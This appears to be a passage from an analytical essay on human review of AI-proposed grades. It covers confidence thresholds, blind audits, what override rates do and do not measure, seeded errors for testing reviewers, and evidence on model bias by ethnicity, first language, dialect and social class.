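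The model alone graded 70.4% of answers correctly. When the researchers set aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence, accuracy on the rest rose to about 90%. For every 1,000 answers, a teacher would review 400, which would include about 236 of the 296 wrong grades, or four-fifths of the errors. But about 60 of the 600 accepted grades would still be wrong, which is too many for most exams. The method also needed 456 marked answers for training.

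Another approach predicts how each student should do on each question. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty from the pattern of scores. In their version, the chance that a student earns a given point is:

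p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the difficulty of the point, and a is how steeply p, the chance of earning the point, rises with ability. If θ is 1, b is 0 and a is 1.5, p is about 0.82. The risk of accepting the model's score is the distance between that score and p. If the model awards the point, the risk is 0.18, and if it gives no point, the risk is 0.82. With a tolerance of 0.3, the system would accept the first decision and send the second to a person.

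The researchers added a separate rule that sends low scores to a person regardless of their risk, because earlier studies had found that models more often reject correct work than accept incorrect work. They tested this on 342 calculus exams graded by GPT-5. Under strict settings, the accepted grades were as accurate as human ones, but about 70% of grading decisions still went to people.

This method is good at finding surprising scores, but it can miss wrong scores that match its predictions. If the model gives a strong student a point she didn't earn, nobody checks it because the score was expected. If a weaker student gets the same point for identical work, the system may flag it. I would be uneasy explaining that to the weaker student, even though the flag only leads to a human check.

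### Setting a threshold

To choose a confidence threshold, a school needs some answers with trusted grades. Teachers grade a few hundred answers without seeing the model's grades, and the model grades the same answers and records its confidence. The school then sorts the answers by confidence and calculates the error rate above each threshold. It picks the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted grades below its limit, and tests it on new answers.

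The sample has to be large enough to show that the error rate is below the chosen limit. If 20 accepted grades contain no errors, the true error rate could still be around 14%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, teachers need to check about 60 accepted grades and find no errors, or check more if any are wrong.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend setting the cut-off for teacher review according to the scores a model produces. They found that 86% of the stated-confidence and verdict-probability values were above 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.5 might sound cautious but would send hardly any answers to a teacher.

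In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on thousands of graded answers, then rescaled its confidence to match its actual accuracy. They chose confidence thresholds on a separate set of graded answers. Answers below the threshold went to a teacher, and the model learned from the corrections. The researchers simulated the teachers with grades already in the data, so every correction was right by definition.

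On one round of 131 answers from a data mining course, the system accepted 35%. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.88 on the accepted answers and 0.54 on the rest, and the average error on the rest was about three times as large. On engineering answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the share accepted from 90% to 45% and increased kappa on the accepted answers from 0.67 to 0.84. Results varied more on primary-school science questions, where kappa on accepted answers was 0.76, 0.41 and 0.72 in three successive rounds, so a threshold that works for one batch can fail on the next.

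These results are largely compatible with the ones from Brussels. The Brussels researchers wanted a threshold that separated harmless variation from real errors, and they had only five gradings by the same model. The systems that worked learned from many marked answers and were designed only to make errors less common among the accepted grades. Routing can reduce a teacher's work if the school accepts some remaining errors, but someone still has to look at every answer if every large error must be caught.

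### How fourteen teachers used explanations and confidence tags

Confidence scores can also guide a teacher who decides for herself when to use the model. In the second part of *Smarter Together*, 14 primary-school teachers in Singapore, with an average of 12 years' experience, each worked through 32 mathematics answers, choosing "Mark myself" or "Use AI" for each one. If a teacher marked an answer herself, the AI's mark stayed hidden. If she chose the AI, she saw its mark, an explanation and a tag for high or low confidence, and could accept the mark or change it.

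Half of the answers came with a staged explanation, which set out the marking guideline, the rubric and the reasoning for each step. The other half came with a short summary of why the AI had taken off marks. The last two columns below cover only the answers where teachers chose to see the AI's mark.

| Explanation | Confidence tag | Teacher accepted the AI's mark | Wrong AI marks changed | Right AI marks changed |
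|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | High | 84% | 57% | 5% |
| Staged | Low | 48% | 62% | 14% |
| Summarized | High | 73% | 64% | 13% |
| Summarized | Low | 38% | 69% | 36% |

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a teacher's change suggests that the AI's mark was wrong:

likelihood ratio = share of wrong marks changed / share of right marks changed

A ratio of 1 would mean that teachers changed right and wrong marks equally often. Uma and colleagues report overall ratios of 11.5 for staged explanations and 4.6 for summarized ones. However, they say in their discussion that teachers changed 14% of right marks with staged explanations and 24% with summaries. Those shares would give ratios of only about 4 and 3, so the exact values are doubtful. The samples are also small, with at most about 56 decisions behind each percentage in the last two columns.

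Even with a ratio of 11.5, most changes may be to marks that were already correct if few marks were wrong to begin with. If 10% of the marks that teachers review are wrong, the odds that any one of them is wrong are 1 to 9. Once a teacher changes a mark, the odds become 11.5 to 9, which is a 56% chance that the original was wrong. With a ratio of 4.6, the chance is 34%. The study included a much higher share of wrong marks to test whether teachers noticed them.

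Staged explanations mainly helped teachers leave correct marks alone, not find wrong ones. With a staged explanation and a high-confidence tag, teachers did not change 43% of the wrong marks they saw. Some said the mark was probably right because the AI had used the correct rubric. A clear explanation can therefore make a wrong mark more convincing, which is a good reason not to rely on explanations alone to catch errors.

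The best arrangement may depend on the length of the question. Teachers marked one- and two-mark questions fastest on their own, though they may have picked the easiest ones. On three- and four-mark questions, they were quicker using the AI with a staged explanation than marking alone. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, the education company that funded the study and employs the teachers, so an independent test would be useful.

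### Auditing the answers nobody reviewed

Suppose a school sends a teacher 200 of 1,000 answers, and she overrides the model's score on 40. The other 800 answers keep the model's score. The school has no direct evidence that those 800 scores are right, though it could assume so because the model was confident.

A teacher grades 80 of the 800 unrouted answers, picked at random, without seeing M. She finds 4 errors, or 5%. If the rest are similar, the 800 contain about 40 errors, in addition to the 40 she corrected among the routed answers. The routing would then have found only about half of the model's errors.

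With a sample of 80, the 95% range for the error rate is about 2.0% to 12.2%, or roughly 16 to 97 errors among the 800 answers. If all 40 overrides were correct, teachers reviewing the routed answers found between 29% and 71% of the errors. Auditing 320 answers and finding 16 errors would narrow the range to roughly 25 to 64 errors, but would take another two hours of grading.

The audit needs to be blind because an auditor who sees the model's score would miss some errors. If she saw M and noticed only 57% of wrong scores, as teachers did with staged explanations and high-confidence tags, the 4 errors she found would correspond to about 7 in the sample and 70 in all 800. The software should also choose the sample, since a teacher may prefer short or interesting answers.

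The auditor can also be wrong. If the model's score was right on two of the four answers she counted as errors, her estimate of the error rate is twice as high as it should be. A second marker who has seen neither score should therefore grade any answer on which she and the model disagree. This adds only a few minutes. If errors matter most around the pass mark, the school can audit more answers there, but it should then estimate that group's error rate separately before combining it with the rest.

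An audit should also sample the 160 scores that the teacher accepted among the 200 routed answers, because she may have missed errors, especially if she saw M first. The school can test her attention more directly with seeded errors, which are scores it knows to be wrong, but it needs a random audit to estimate how many mistakes have reached students.

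## What an override rate measures

If teachers change 50 of 1,000 provisional scores, the override rate is 5%. That figure depends on how often the model was wrong, but also on how many of its errors the teachers noticed and how many correct scores they changed. Four quantities describe this:

- o, the override rate
- e, the share of provisional scores that are wrong
- h, the share of wrong scores that teachers override
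- f, the share of right scores that teachers override

Overrides of wrong scores make up e × h of all scores. The other 1 − e of the scores are right, and overrides of those make up (1 − e) × f. Together:

o = e h + (1 − e) f

The log contains only o. Very different values of e, h and f can produce the same rate.

### Two schools with 50 overrides each

Schools A and B each review 1,000 answers. For simplicity, assume that whenever a teacher overrides a wrong score, she enters the right one.

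| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong provisional scores | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong scores overridden | 36 | 40 |
| Right scores overridden | 14 | 10 |
| Override rate (o) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of scores that are wrong (e) | 4% | 20% |
| Share of wrong scores overridden (h) | 90% | 20% |
| Share of right scores overridden (f) | 1.5% | 1.25% |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 72% | 80% |
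| Errors left after review | 18 | 170 |

School A has a good model and attentive teachers. School B has a poor model, and its teachers miss four out of five errors. After review, B's students have more than nine times as many wrong grades as A's, but both schools log the same override rate.

Checking only the overrides makes the comparison more misleading, because it leaves out the errors that teachers missed. Teachers were right in 80% of the cases where they changed a score at B, against 72% at A, but B's teachers left 160 wrong scores unchanged. B's overrides are also more likely to be justified because wrong scores are more common there. A teacher who picked scores to change at random would pick a wrong one 20% of the time at B and 4% of the time at A.

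Real results would be somewhat worse than the table, because a teacher who overrides a wrong score may enter another wrong one.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. If A's rate doubled next term, the model's grading might have got worse, the teachers might have become more careful, or they might have started changing scores that were fine. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about human oversight in general and recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases.

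### How much disagreement it takes to change a score

Teachers don't change every score they disagree with. Suppose the difference between a teacher's unaided score and the model's, H − M, follows a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. If she overrides only when the difference is larger than some threshold, the override rate depends heavily on that threshold:

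| Smallest difference she acts on | Override rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 62% |
| 1 point | 32% |
| 1.5 points | 13% |
| 2 points | 5% |

The model and the teacher's opinions are the same in every row. Only her threshold for overriding a score changes, and that may depend on how tired she is, whether the grade counts, and how many clicks a change takes. Anchoring has the same effect as a higher threshold. If seeing M moves her own score halfway toward it, a teacher with a threshold of 0.5 overrides 32% of scores instead of 62%.

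A trial at the University of Michigan shows how much the purpose of a change matters. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a tool that teaching assistants used on essays in an introductory economics course. For each item in a long rubric, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The assistants could change any of these, and across 703 essays they reversed thousands of judgements but moved a highlight only 11 times.

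In interviews, the assistants said they corrected judgements because they used them to set scores, but saw little value in fixing a highlight once they had found the relevant passage. An analyst with only the log would not know this and might conclude that the highlighting was almost perfect.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A school can use seeded errors to estimate h, the share of wrong scores its teachers override. If School B plants 50 wrong scores and its teachers change 10 of them, the estimate of h is 20%.

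Exam boards use a related method to check human markers. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, explains in *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) that senior examiners choose some answers before marking begins and agree a definitive mark for each. An ordinary examiner then marks these answers without knowing when they will appear. If her mark is too far from the definitive one, the board may give her guidance, retrain her or stop her from marking. This tests her marking, because she sees no other mark before giving her own. To test a teacher's review of a model's work, the school has to show the teacher a wrong score and see whether she changes it.

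Good seeded errors are hard to make. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 experts to rate teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, first alone and then with an AI's scores on screen. The researchers planted 34 errors by moving some of the AI's scores by at least two points, but had to discard 8, in some cases because the experts' own ratings did not show clearly what the right score was. The remaining 26 were large errors that a viewer could verify from the video. A school that used only errors like these would probably overestimate h, since many of a model's real mistakes are smaller or more debatable. Wrong scores found in earlier audits of the same model make more realistic seeds.

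The test should also count changes to scores rather than doubts about them, because a teacher who doubts a provisional score but submits it anyway has not helped the student. Dong and colleagues asked the experts how far they agreed with each AI score, but revising their own score was optional. Given one planted error and one correct score, the experts' agreement ratings would identify the error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

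No real student should receive a seeded score. Ofqual describes a system in which the definitive mark counts toward the candidate's result, whatever mark the tested examiner enters. Grading software can do the same by replacing the reviewed score with the reference score before releasing results. It must also replace the comment, which may explain why the student lost a mark she earned. Using answers from earlier years avoids the problem, provided the teachers don't recognize them.

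If teachers check more carefully during a week of announced seeding, the estimate of h applies only to that week. Permanent seeding avoids this problem, and the extra care may be worth having. However, teachers who expect planted errors may also start changing correct scores, which raises f. It seems fairest to tell staff that seeding happens, but not when or in which answers.

The number of seeds may matter too. Adding 50 to School A's 1,000 answers would raise the share of wrong scores in the queue from 4% to 8.6%, and reviewers who find more errors may look harder. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looking for wrong financial figures in drafts checked more when told that errors were more common. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. The experiment tested one model, so it isn't direct evidence about teachers, but a school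 could test the idea by varying its own seeding rate.

### From the override rate to the error rate

Once a school knows h and f, it can rearrange the first formula to find the share of wrong scores:

e = (o − f) / (h − f)

A random audit by markers who see neither score provides f: among the answers where the model was right, it is the share that the teachers changed. At School B, o is 5%, h is 20% and f is 1.25%, so:

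e = (0.05 − 0.0125) / (0.20 − 0.0125) = 0.0375 / 0.1875 = 0.20

This recovers B's error rate of 20%, four times its override rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the same correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, where h is the test's sensitivity and f is one minus its specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the correction to models that grade other models' output.

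When h and f are close together, a small change in the override rate changes the estimate a lot, because the formula divides by h − f. If h is 6% and f is 4%, an override rate of 5% implies that half of the scores are wrong, and a rate of 5.5% implies that three-quarters are. The estimate is also negative if o is below f, which can easily happen in a small sample.

A log with no overrides may mean that every score was right or that nobody checked them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checkers that miss most defects, concludes that without independent human data, a reported defect rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

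Small samples leave h uncertain even in ordinary cases. If School B's teachers catch 10 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% range for h is about 11% to 33%. With o and f fixed, the error rate could be anywhere from 12% to 38%. If they catch 40 of 200, the range for h narrows to 15% to 27%. Exam boards use far fewer seeds for each marker. According to WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, examiners for this Welsh board mark eight seeds per question. That may be enough to identify a very inaccurate marker, but a teacher who caught six of eight seeded errors could have a true h anywhere from about 41% to 93%.

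The estimate of f is a bigger problem. Suppose markers regrade 200 of School B's answers and find that the model was right on 160, of which teachers had changed 2. That gives the correct f of 1.25%, but the range is about 0.3% to 4.4%. Even if h were known exactly, e could then be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

The same 200 answers provide a much simpler estimate. The markers found the model wrong on 40 of them, so e is 20%, with a range of 15% to 26%. A school that can have a random sample of this size marked should estimate the error rate directly from it, and use seeded errors to learn how well its teachers review.

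The override rate is more useful when the school can't regrade such a sample. It can regrade just the 50 overridden answers, mixed with others so that the markers don't know which are disputed. At half a minute each, the 50 take 25 minutes. If 40 of the overrides were justified and teachers catch one in five seeded errors, about 40 / 0.20, or 200, scores were wrong before review. This estimate still depends on realistic seeded errors, but it doesn't require a separate estimate of f.

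### What the FeedbackWriter log shows

The Michigan trial offers a rare chance to apply the formula to a real log of scores. It involved 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in early 2025. The assistants had all earned an A or A+ in the course and trained for a semester in giving feedback. Lu and colleagues report that they kept 21,523 of the model's judgements (88.7%) and reversed 2,747 (11.3%).

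The university's account, *AI Helps Draft Better Feedback, But Human Oversight Remains Essential* (France, 2026), treats unchanged judgements as agreement and reports that the assistants agreed with about 88% of the AI's judgements. Lu and colleagues also cite the 88.7% to support using the model to score essays in their analysis. But the assistants could see each judgement before deciding. They said in interviews that they formed their own view first, although the log cannot show whether they did.

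A separate check gives better evidence. An expert judged 60 randomly chosen essays against 35 rubric items each, making 2,100 judgements over more than 13 hours. A scorer using the same model and procedure as FeedbackWriter matched the expert 84.6% of the time. If the expert was right and these essays were typical, e was about 15%.

Even if every override was justified, the assistants reversed at most 11.3 / 15.4, or 73%, of the wrong judgements. If they also changed 2% of the right ones, that share, h, falls to about 62%. At least a quarter of the model's errors would have remained after review by trained graders who spent as long grading as they did without the tool. This estimate is rough because another expert might have judged some of the items differently.

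The true figure may be even lower, because the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It also reports an average of 2.83 reversals per essay, or about 1,990 across 703 essays, which is well below 2,747. If 1,990 is right, the assistants changed about 8% of judgements and caught at most about half of the errors.

The rate also differed between the course's two assignments. Assistants reversed 4.4 to 4.7 judgements per essay on the first and about 0.7 on the second, or roughly 13% and 2% of the rubric items. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second assignment's clearer rubrics. They may be right, but the trial swapped the groups halfway through, so different assistants used the tool on each assignment, and some of the drop could be due to differences between them.

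The expert's check suggests that clearer rubrics are not the whole explanation. Half of the 60 essays came from each assignment, and the model's average error rate across them was 15.4%. If the model was wrong on only 2% of items in the second assignment, it must have been wrong on about 29% in the first, where assistants changed only about 13%. If the two error rates were closer, the assistants on the second assignment left most of the model's errors uncorrected.

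The assistants found the model stricter than they were and preferred it that way. One explained that she might skip over something the model had wrongly approved. In the Greek experiment, by contrast, an AI label made teachers correct a harsh score less fully. If reviewers do catch strict errors more often than lenient ones, review will push grades upward. For example, if a model makes ten errors in each direction and teachers fix eight of the strict ones and four of the lenient ones, two students are left with too little credit and six with too much.

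The override rate also depends on whether a report counts items or essays. If each of an essay's 35 items had an independent 11.3% chance of being changed, the rate would be about 11% by item, but about 98% by essay, counting every essay with at least one override. A log that records only total marks can miss overrides that cancel out. On one exam paper in the Claude Code study, AlGhamdi took a mark off for a crossed-out multiple-choice answer and added one for a drawing. The total stayed the same, so such a log would have recorded an acceptance.

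### Changes to comments

Most other published logs cover comments, or mix comments with scores. In FeedbackWriter, a judgement stood unless the assistant reversed it, but the comment box stayed empty until she inserted a suggestion or wrote her own text, so an assistant who did nothing accepted the judgement but not the suggested comment. The assistants wrote 6,121 comments and inserted an AI draft 3,141 times and an older comment from the instructors' collection 1,348 times. They edited 806 of these suggestions after inserting them, usually to add a hint, point to a passage or shorten the text, and these edits don't mean that the score was wrong.

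On Tutoria, teachers sent 77.8% of the model's draft comments unchanged, but *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* reports that editing varied widely among teachers. About half of the 117 teachers never edited a draft, a quarter edited more than a third of theirs, and the top tenth edited around two-thirds.

Some of the teachers who never edited may have had few drafts to edit. The average was 11.5 drafts per teacher, but the spread was very uneven, so many must have seen only a few. A teacher who edits one draft in five on average will still leave her first five unchanged about a third of the time, so it would be unfair to call her careless on that evidence.

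An override rate for messages isn't much use if it counts a trivial edit the same as a corrected explanation. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors on Eedi, a British mathematics platform, checked 3,617 messages that a Google model had drafted for students. They sent 74.4% unchanged. Of the messages they edited, 17.7% differed from the draft by ten characters or fewer, often because the tutor had deleted an emoji.

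An override rate is even harder to interpret when it combines scores and comments. *CoGrader* (2025) describes a research system for grading project reports, which shares its name with the commercial essay grader. Instructors changed an average of 64% of the system's scores and comments on one type of criterion. They may have disagreed with most of the scores, or accepted nearly all of them and rewritten the comments.

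The University of Washington's pilot with 19 teachers has no override rate, but its survey and interviews suggest that teachers had reason to change scores. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, a marine biology teacher says the tool scored some students out of 20 on a 10-point test. An engineering teacher saw it take off points for things that weren't in the rubric. Of the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 18% called the written feedback incorrect or misleading and another 24% found it vague or unhelpful. The researchers conclude that teachers did not treat the AI's output as final, but they base this conclusion on what volunteer teachers said.

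Measured review times are also scarce. FeedbackWriter timed each essay from the first recorded action to the last, which leaves out any reading before the first click. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), which describes a tool for handwritten science and mathematics work, claims time savings of 40 to 80%, but it calculates them with a formula that counts no review time for answers the model graded correctly and with high confidence. A teacher can't know which of the confident scores are correct without checking them, and checking would reduce the savings.

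### Good reasons to change a score that fits the rubric

Teachers sometimes have good reasons to override a score even when the model applied the rubric correctly:

- The question is flawed. A misprint makes a physics problem impossible, so the teacher gives everyone the mark.
- The rubric leaves out a valid method, or a convention the class has agreed on, such as which steps of a proof students may skip.
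- The teacher knows something relevant about the student. For example, the school may have agreed not to penalize a dyslexic student's spelling.
- The model saw only part of the work, because a scan cut off the last line.
- The score is on the wrong scale. Changing 18 out of 20 to 9 out of 10 looks like a nine-point disagreement in the log, but the teacher agrees with the model completely.
- The teacher suspects copying. One Tutoria teacher replaced a comment praising a correct answer with a warning about plagiarism.

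Knowing the student doesn't justify raising a grade because she is pleasant or tries hard, unless the rubric rewards effort.

These cases complicate the formula because, if the reference score comes from markers who saw only the answer and the rubric, each of these overrides counts toward f, as though the teacher had spoiled a correct score. If a misprint in one question leads a teacher to change the scores of all 30 students in a class, those changes account for 3 of the 5 percentage points in the override rate for a log of 1,000 answers. The markers who set the reference scores need to know about such problems, or the school should count these overrides separately.

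A field for the teacher's reason makes that possible and can also show what to fix. Five of AlGhamdi's seven corrections to Claude Code's marks had the same cause, credit for keywords on two written questions, so the instructions for those two questions need rewriting.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording how people review AI work, adds a yes-or-no flag for whether the reviewer kept the underlying decision. A teacher would set it to yes if she left the 2 on the puddle answer and rewrote the explanation, and to no if she changed the 2 to a 3. Many changes of the first kind suggest that the model reaches acceptable scores but explains them badly, which needs a different fix from wrong scores.

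Writing reasons only for overrides takes little time. At 15 seconds each, School B's 50 overrides would need less than 13 minutes. The bigger problem is that teachers may override less often. If having to explain a change raises a teacher's threshold from half a point to a full point, her override rate in the earlier example falls from 62% to 32%, and the model appears to have improved. A short menu of reasons is quicker than a text box, but a busy teacher may just pick the first option.

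Asking for reasons only when teachers disagree also makes acceptance the easier choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for agreement too, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Even at five seconds each, giving reasons for School B's 950 acceptances would add about 80 minutes. If the software instead asked about one acceptance in 20, chosen at random after the teacher had decided, this would take about four minutes. It could ask, for example, which sentence in the student's answer earned the second point, which is difficult to say without having read the answer.

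## What disagreement shows about bias between groups of students

A school may also compare how much teachers change the scores of different groups of students. Suppose groups A and B write equally good answers, worth 7 out of 10 on average. The table gives average scores at three schools. Assume for now that teachers ignore the displayed score, so F is the score they would have given without seeing it.

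| School | M, group A | M, group B | F, group A | F, group B | Average change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers mark B too low | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Model marks B too high | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | −0.4 |
| Both mark B too low | 7.0 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0 |

Teachers at both schools lower group B's scores by 0.4 points. At one school the teachers are biased and create an unfair gap, while at the other they are fair and remove a gap caused by a model that favors group B. Where the teachers and the model both mark group B 0.4 points too low on average, the log contains no changes.

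The M columns differ between the schools. This difference would settle the question if the school knew that both groups wrote equally well, but it usually doesn't know that. A log in which teachers lower B from 7.4 to 7.0 could also come from a school where B's answers deserve 7.4 and the teachers mark them down.

More generally, let t be the number of points by which teachers favor B over A for equally good work, and m the same figure for the model. Negative values mean that B is at a disadvantage. If teachers give the displayed score a weight of w, the log shows:

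change for B − change for A = (1 − w) × (t − m)

The log gives only one number, which is not enough to determine both t and m. Anchoring also shrinks that number. When w is 0.5, teachers lower B's scores by only 0.2, both at the school where the teachers are biased and at the school where the model is. B's final grades are then 0.2 too low at the first school and 0.2 too high at the second.

Teachers can also correct the model unevenly. Suppose the model grades every student one point too low, and teachers add back 0.8 points for students in group A but only 0.4 for those in group B. The model's error is the same for both groups, but the teachers leave more of it in group B's grades. An analyst who assumes the teachers' grades are correct would wrongly conclude that the model under-graded group A more.

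### Model scores compared with human scores

A difference in average scores between groups is weak evidence of bias, because the groups' work may differ in quality. The Learning Agency, an American education research company, reports in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* that ChatGPT gave Black students moderately lower scores than Asian and Pacific Islander students, but it calls demographic bias minimal. Both findings can be true if human raters' scores showed a similar gap between the groups.

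Most researchers test whether the gap between model and human scores is wider for one group than for another. In 2024, researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) had GPT-4o score 13,121 student essays on a scale of 1 to 6. According to The Hechinger Report, human raters gave an average score of 3.7 and GPT-4o gave 2.8. For Asian American students the averages were 4.3 and 3.2, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for other groups.

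The additional 0.2 points may have had little to do with ethnicity. GPT-4o gave only three 6s where humans gave 732, and the Hechinger Report suggests that this could have hurt Asian Americans, who had the highest human scores. The averages fit that explanation. If the model added only two-thirds of a point for each extra point from human raters, any group with a human average of 4.3 would average 3.2 from the model (2.8 + 0.67 × 0.6). This would still disadvantage strong writers and any group with many of them.

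A later ETS study, *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* by Badola, Zhang and Li, reports that language models struggled to predict students' race from their essays. This also makes it seem less likely that models react directly to ethnicity, but a model can still penalize a style that is more common in one group without being able to identify the group.

### First language

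The largest recent study of first-language bias is Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026). He trained Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download, on 480 scored essays and had it score 12,100 others from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. There were 1,100 essays for each of 11 first languages. ETS has published only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band.

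Essays by native speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than those by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese in every band. The average difference, on a scale that runs to 5, was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Among essays that ETS had put in the high band, the model moved 48% of those by Japanese speakers down to medium, but only 14% of those by German speakers.

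The model scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high. The number of training essays from each group doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Korean speakers had written 56 and Spanish speakers 52.

The bands are wide, though, and German speakers' high-band essays may have been better than Japanese speakers'. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, I estimate from each group's share of each band that the European group's medium-band essays were roughly 0.1 points better on average than the East Asian group's. Errors by the human raters could raise this to perhaps 0.2, because a medium-band essay from a stronger group is more likely to have had harsh raters. That still leaves some of the 0.33 unexplained, which could be due to model bias or to human raters being too generous to East Asian writers. Gayed says that the data cannot separate real differences in quality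 from bias, and that the original ETS scores or an independent second rating would be needed to do so.

Results for younger students are milder. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested three models on 541 essays from American third- and fourth-graders, many of whom were still learning English. Kappa with a human rater was lower for these children with every model:

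| Model | English learners | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The models' squared errors, however, did not clearly differ between English learners and other students. English learners' scores may have been closer together, which lowers kappa. After accounting for the human score, English learner status explained only 0.9 to 1.6% more of the variation in the gap between model and human scores. An older scoring program, descended from Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade, agreed better with humans overall but made clearly larger errors on English learners' essays.

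Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess the first-language background of American students using only the text of 5,592 essays on six topics. It was right 75 to 87% of the time, depending on the topic. About 90% of the students were native speakers, so guessing "native" every time would have been more accurate on five of the six topics. GPT-4o beat this simple guess only on the topic with many non-native writers, by 86% to 75%.

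In a separate session, GPT-4o scored the same essays from 1 to 6. Its average error was about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones when it had correctly identified the writer's background, and about the same for both groups when it had not. Recognizing a student as non-native may not have caused the larger errors, because the essays it recognized probably contained more unusual phrasing, which may have affected the score directly. Five of the six topics also had only 26 to 60 non-native writers each. Differences by gender were close to zero.

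Two other studies found little or no bias under favorable conditions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, trained scoring models on middle-school science answers. They found no bias when the training data included about 1,000 or more English learners, but saw possible problems with about 200. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), which covers a French test, reports no bias by gender and a small effect of language only among essays on which the human raters agreed poorly.

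### The same answer in a different style

Researchers can avoid mistaking real differences in quality for bias by changing one feature of an answer while keeping its content the same. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two models graded all the versions from 1 to 10 and were told to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

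On essays, the models deducted points anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The deductions in mathematics and programming were mostly close to zero. In mathematics, though, the models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, so a small penalty would have been hard to detect. The essay results hold only if the rewritten arguments were as strong as the originals, which is hard to guarantee when formal prose is turned into slang. The researchers wrote all the versions themselves, so the deductions may not be the same size for real students' work.

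Whether it is unfair to deduct marks for grammar depends on what the rubric is meant to measure. An English teacher may properly do so, but a science teacher who wants to know whether a student understands evaporation should not. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports this problem in physics, where students have to explain their reasoning in sentences.

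The evidence on dialect is more reassuring, though narrow. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of ...* looked at four features of African American Vernacular English in students' written mathematics answers, comparing each answer with a version converted to standard English. It found that small changes in the number of dialect features did not affect GPT's scores, but changes to the prompt did.

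### The same answer with a different student

Telling the model who wrote an answer can change the score too, but the direction varies. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* used 652 short texts by adolescents, which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored out of 100 with and without a description of the writer. Adding the description raised scores by about 2.2 points. The increase was 1.7 points for white students and about the same for Hispanic students, with no statistically clear change for Black or Asian students. White students may therefore have gained more than Black students, but the researchers don't report a direct comparison. They also invented the students' religion and social class, which the original data did not include. *Feedback or Filtering?* reports a larger increase, of about one standard deviation, for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview on the same texts.

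*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* put the clues to social class in the work itself. Eight models each graded two sets of mathematics answers 30 times. One set mentioned expensive shops and violin recitals, and the other mentioned discount shops and a pickup truck. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the set that mentioned discount shops about 10 percentage points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo scored it about 2 points lower. Five models showed no difference, but this is hardly evidence that they were fair, because they gave both sets full marks when a third of the answers were wrong.

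The 10-point gap is also doubtful. In the printed example, the answer about the expensive shop ends in $23.03 and the one about the discount shop ends in $23.0. If the models were given the same text, they may have taken off marks for the missing digit.

A single demonstration is even weaker evidence of bias. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), ChatGPT gave an essay 1 point out of 2 when the prompt described the student as white, and 0 when it described the student as Black. A model can give the same essay different scores on two runs with identical prompts, so one pair of scores cannot show how often the label changes the score.

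All of these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. A school that uses a newer model needs to test it, because the older models differed in which details of a student's identity affected the grades they proposed.

### How biased teachers are

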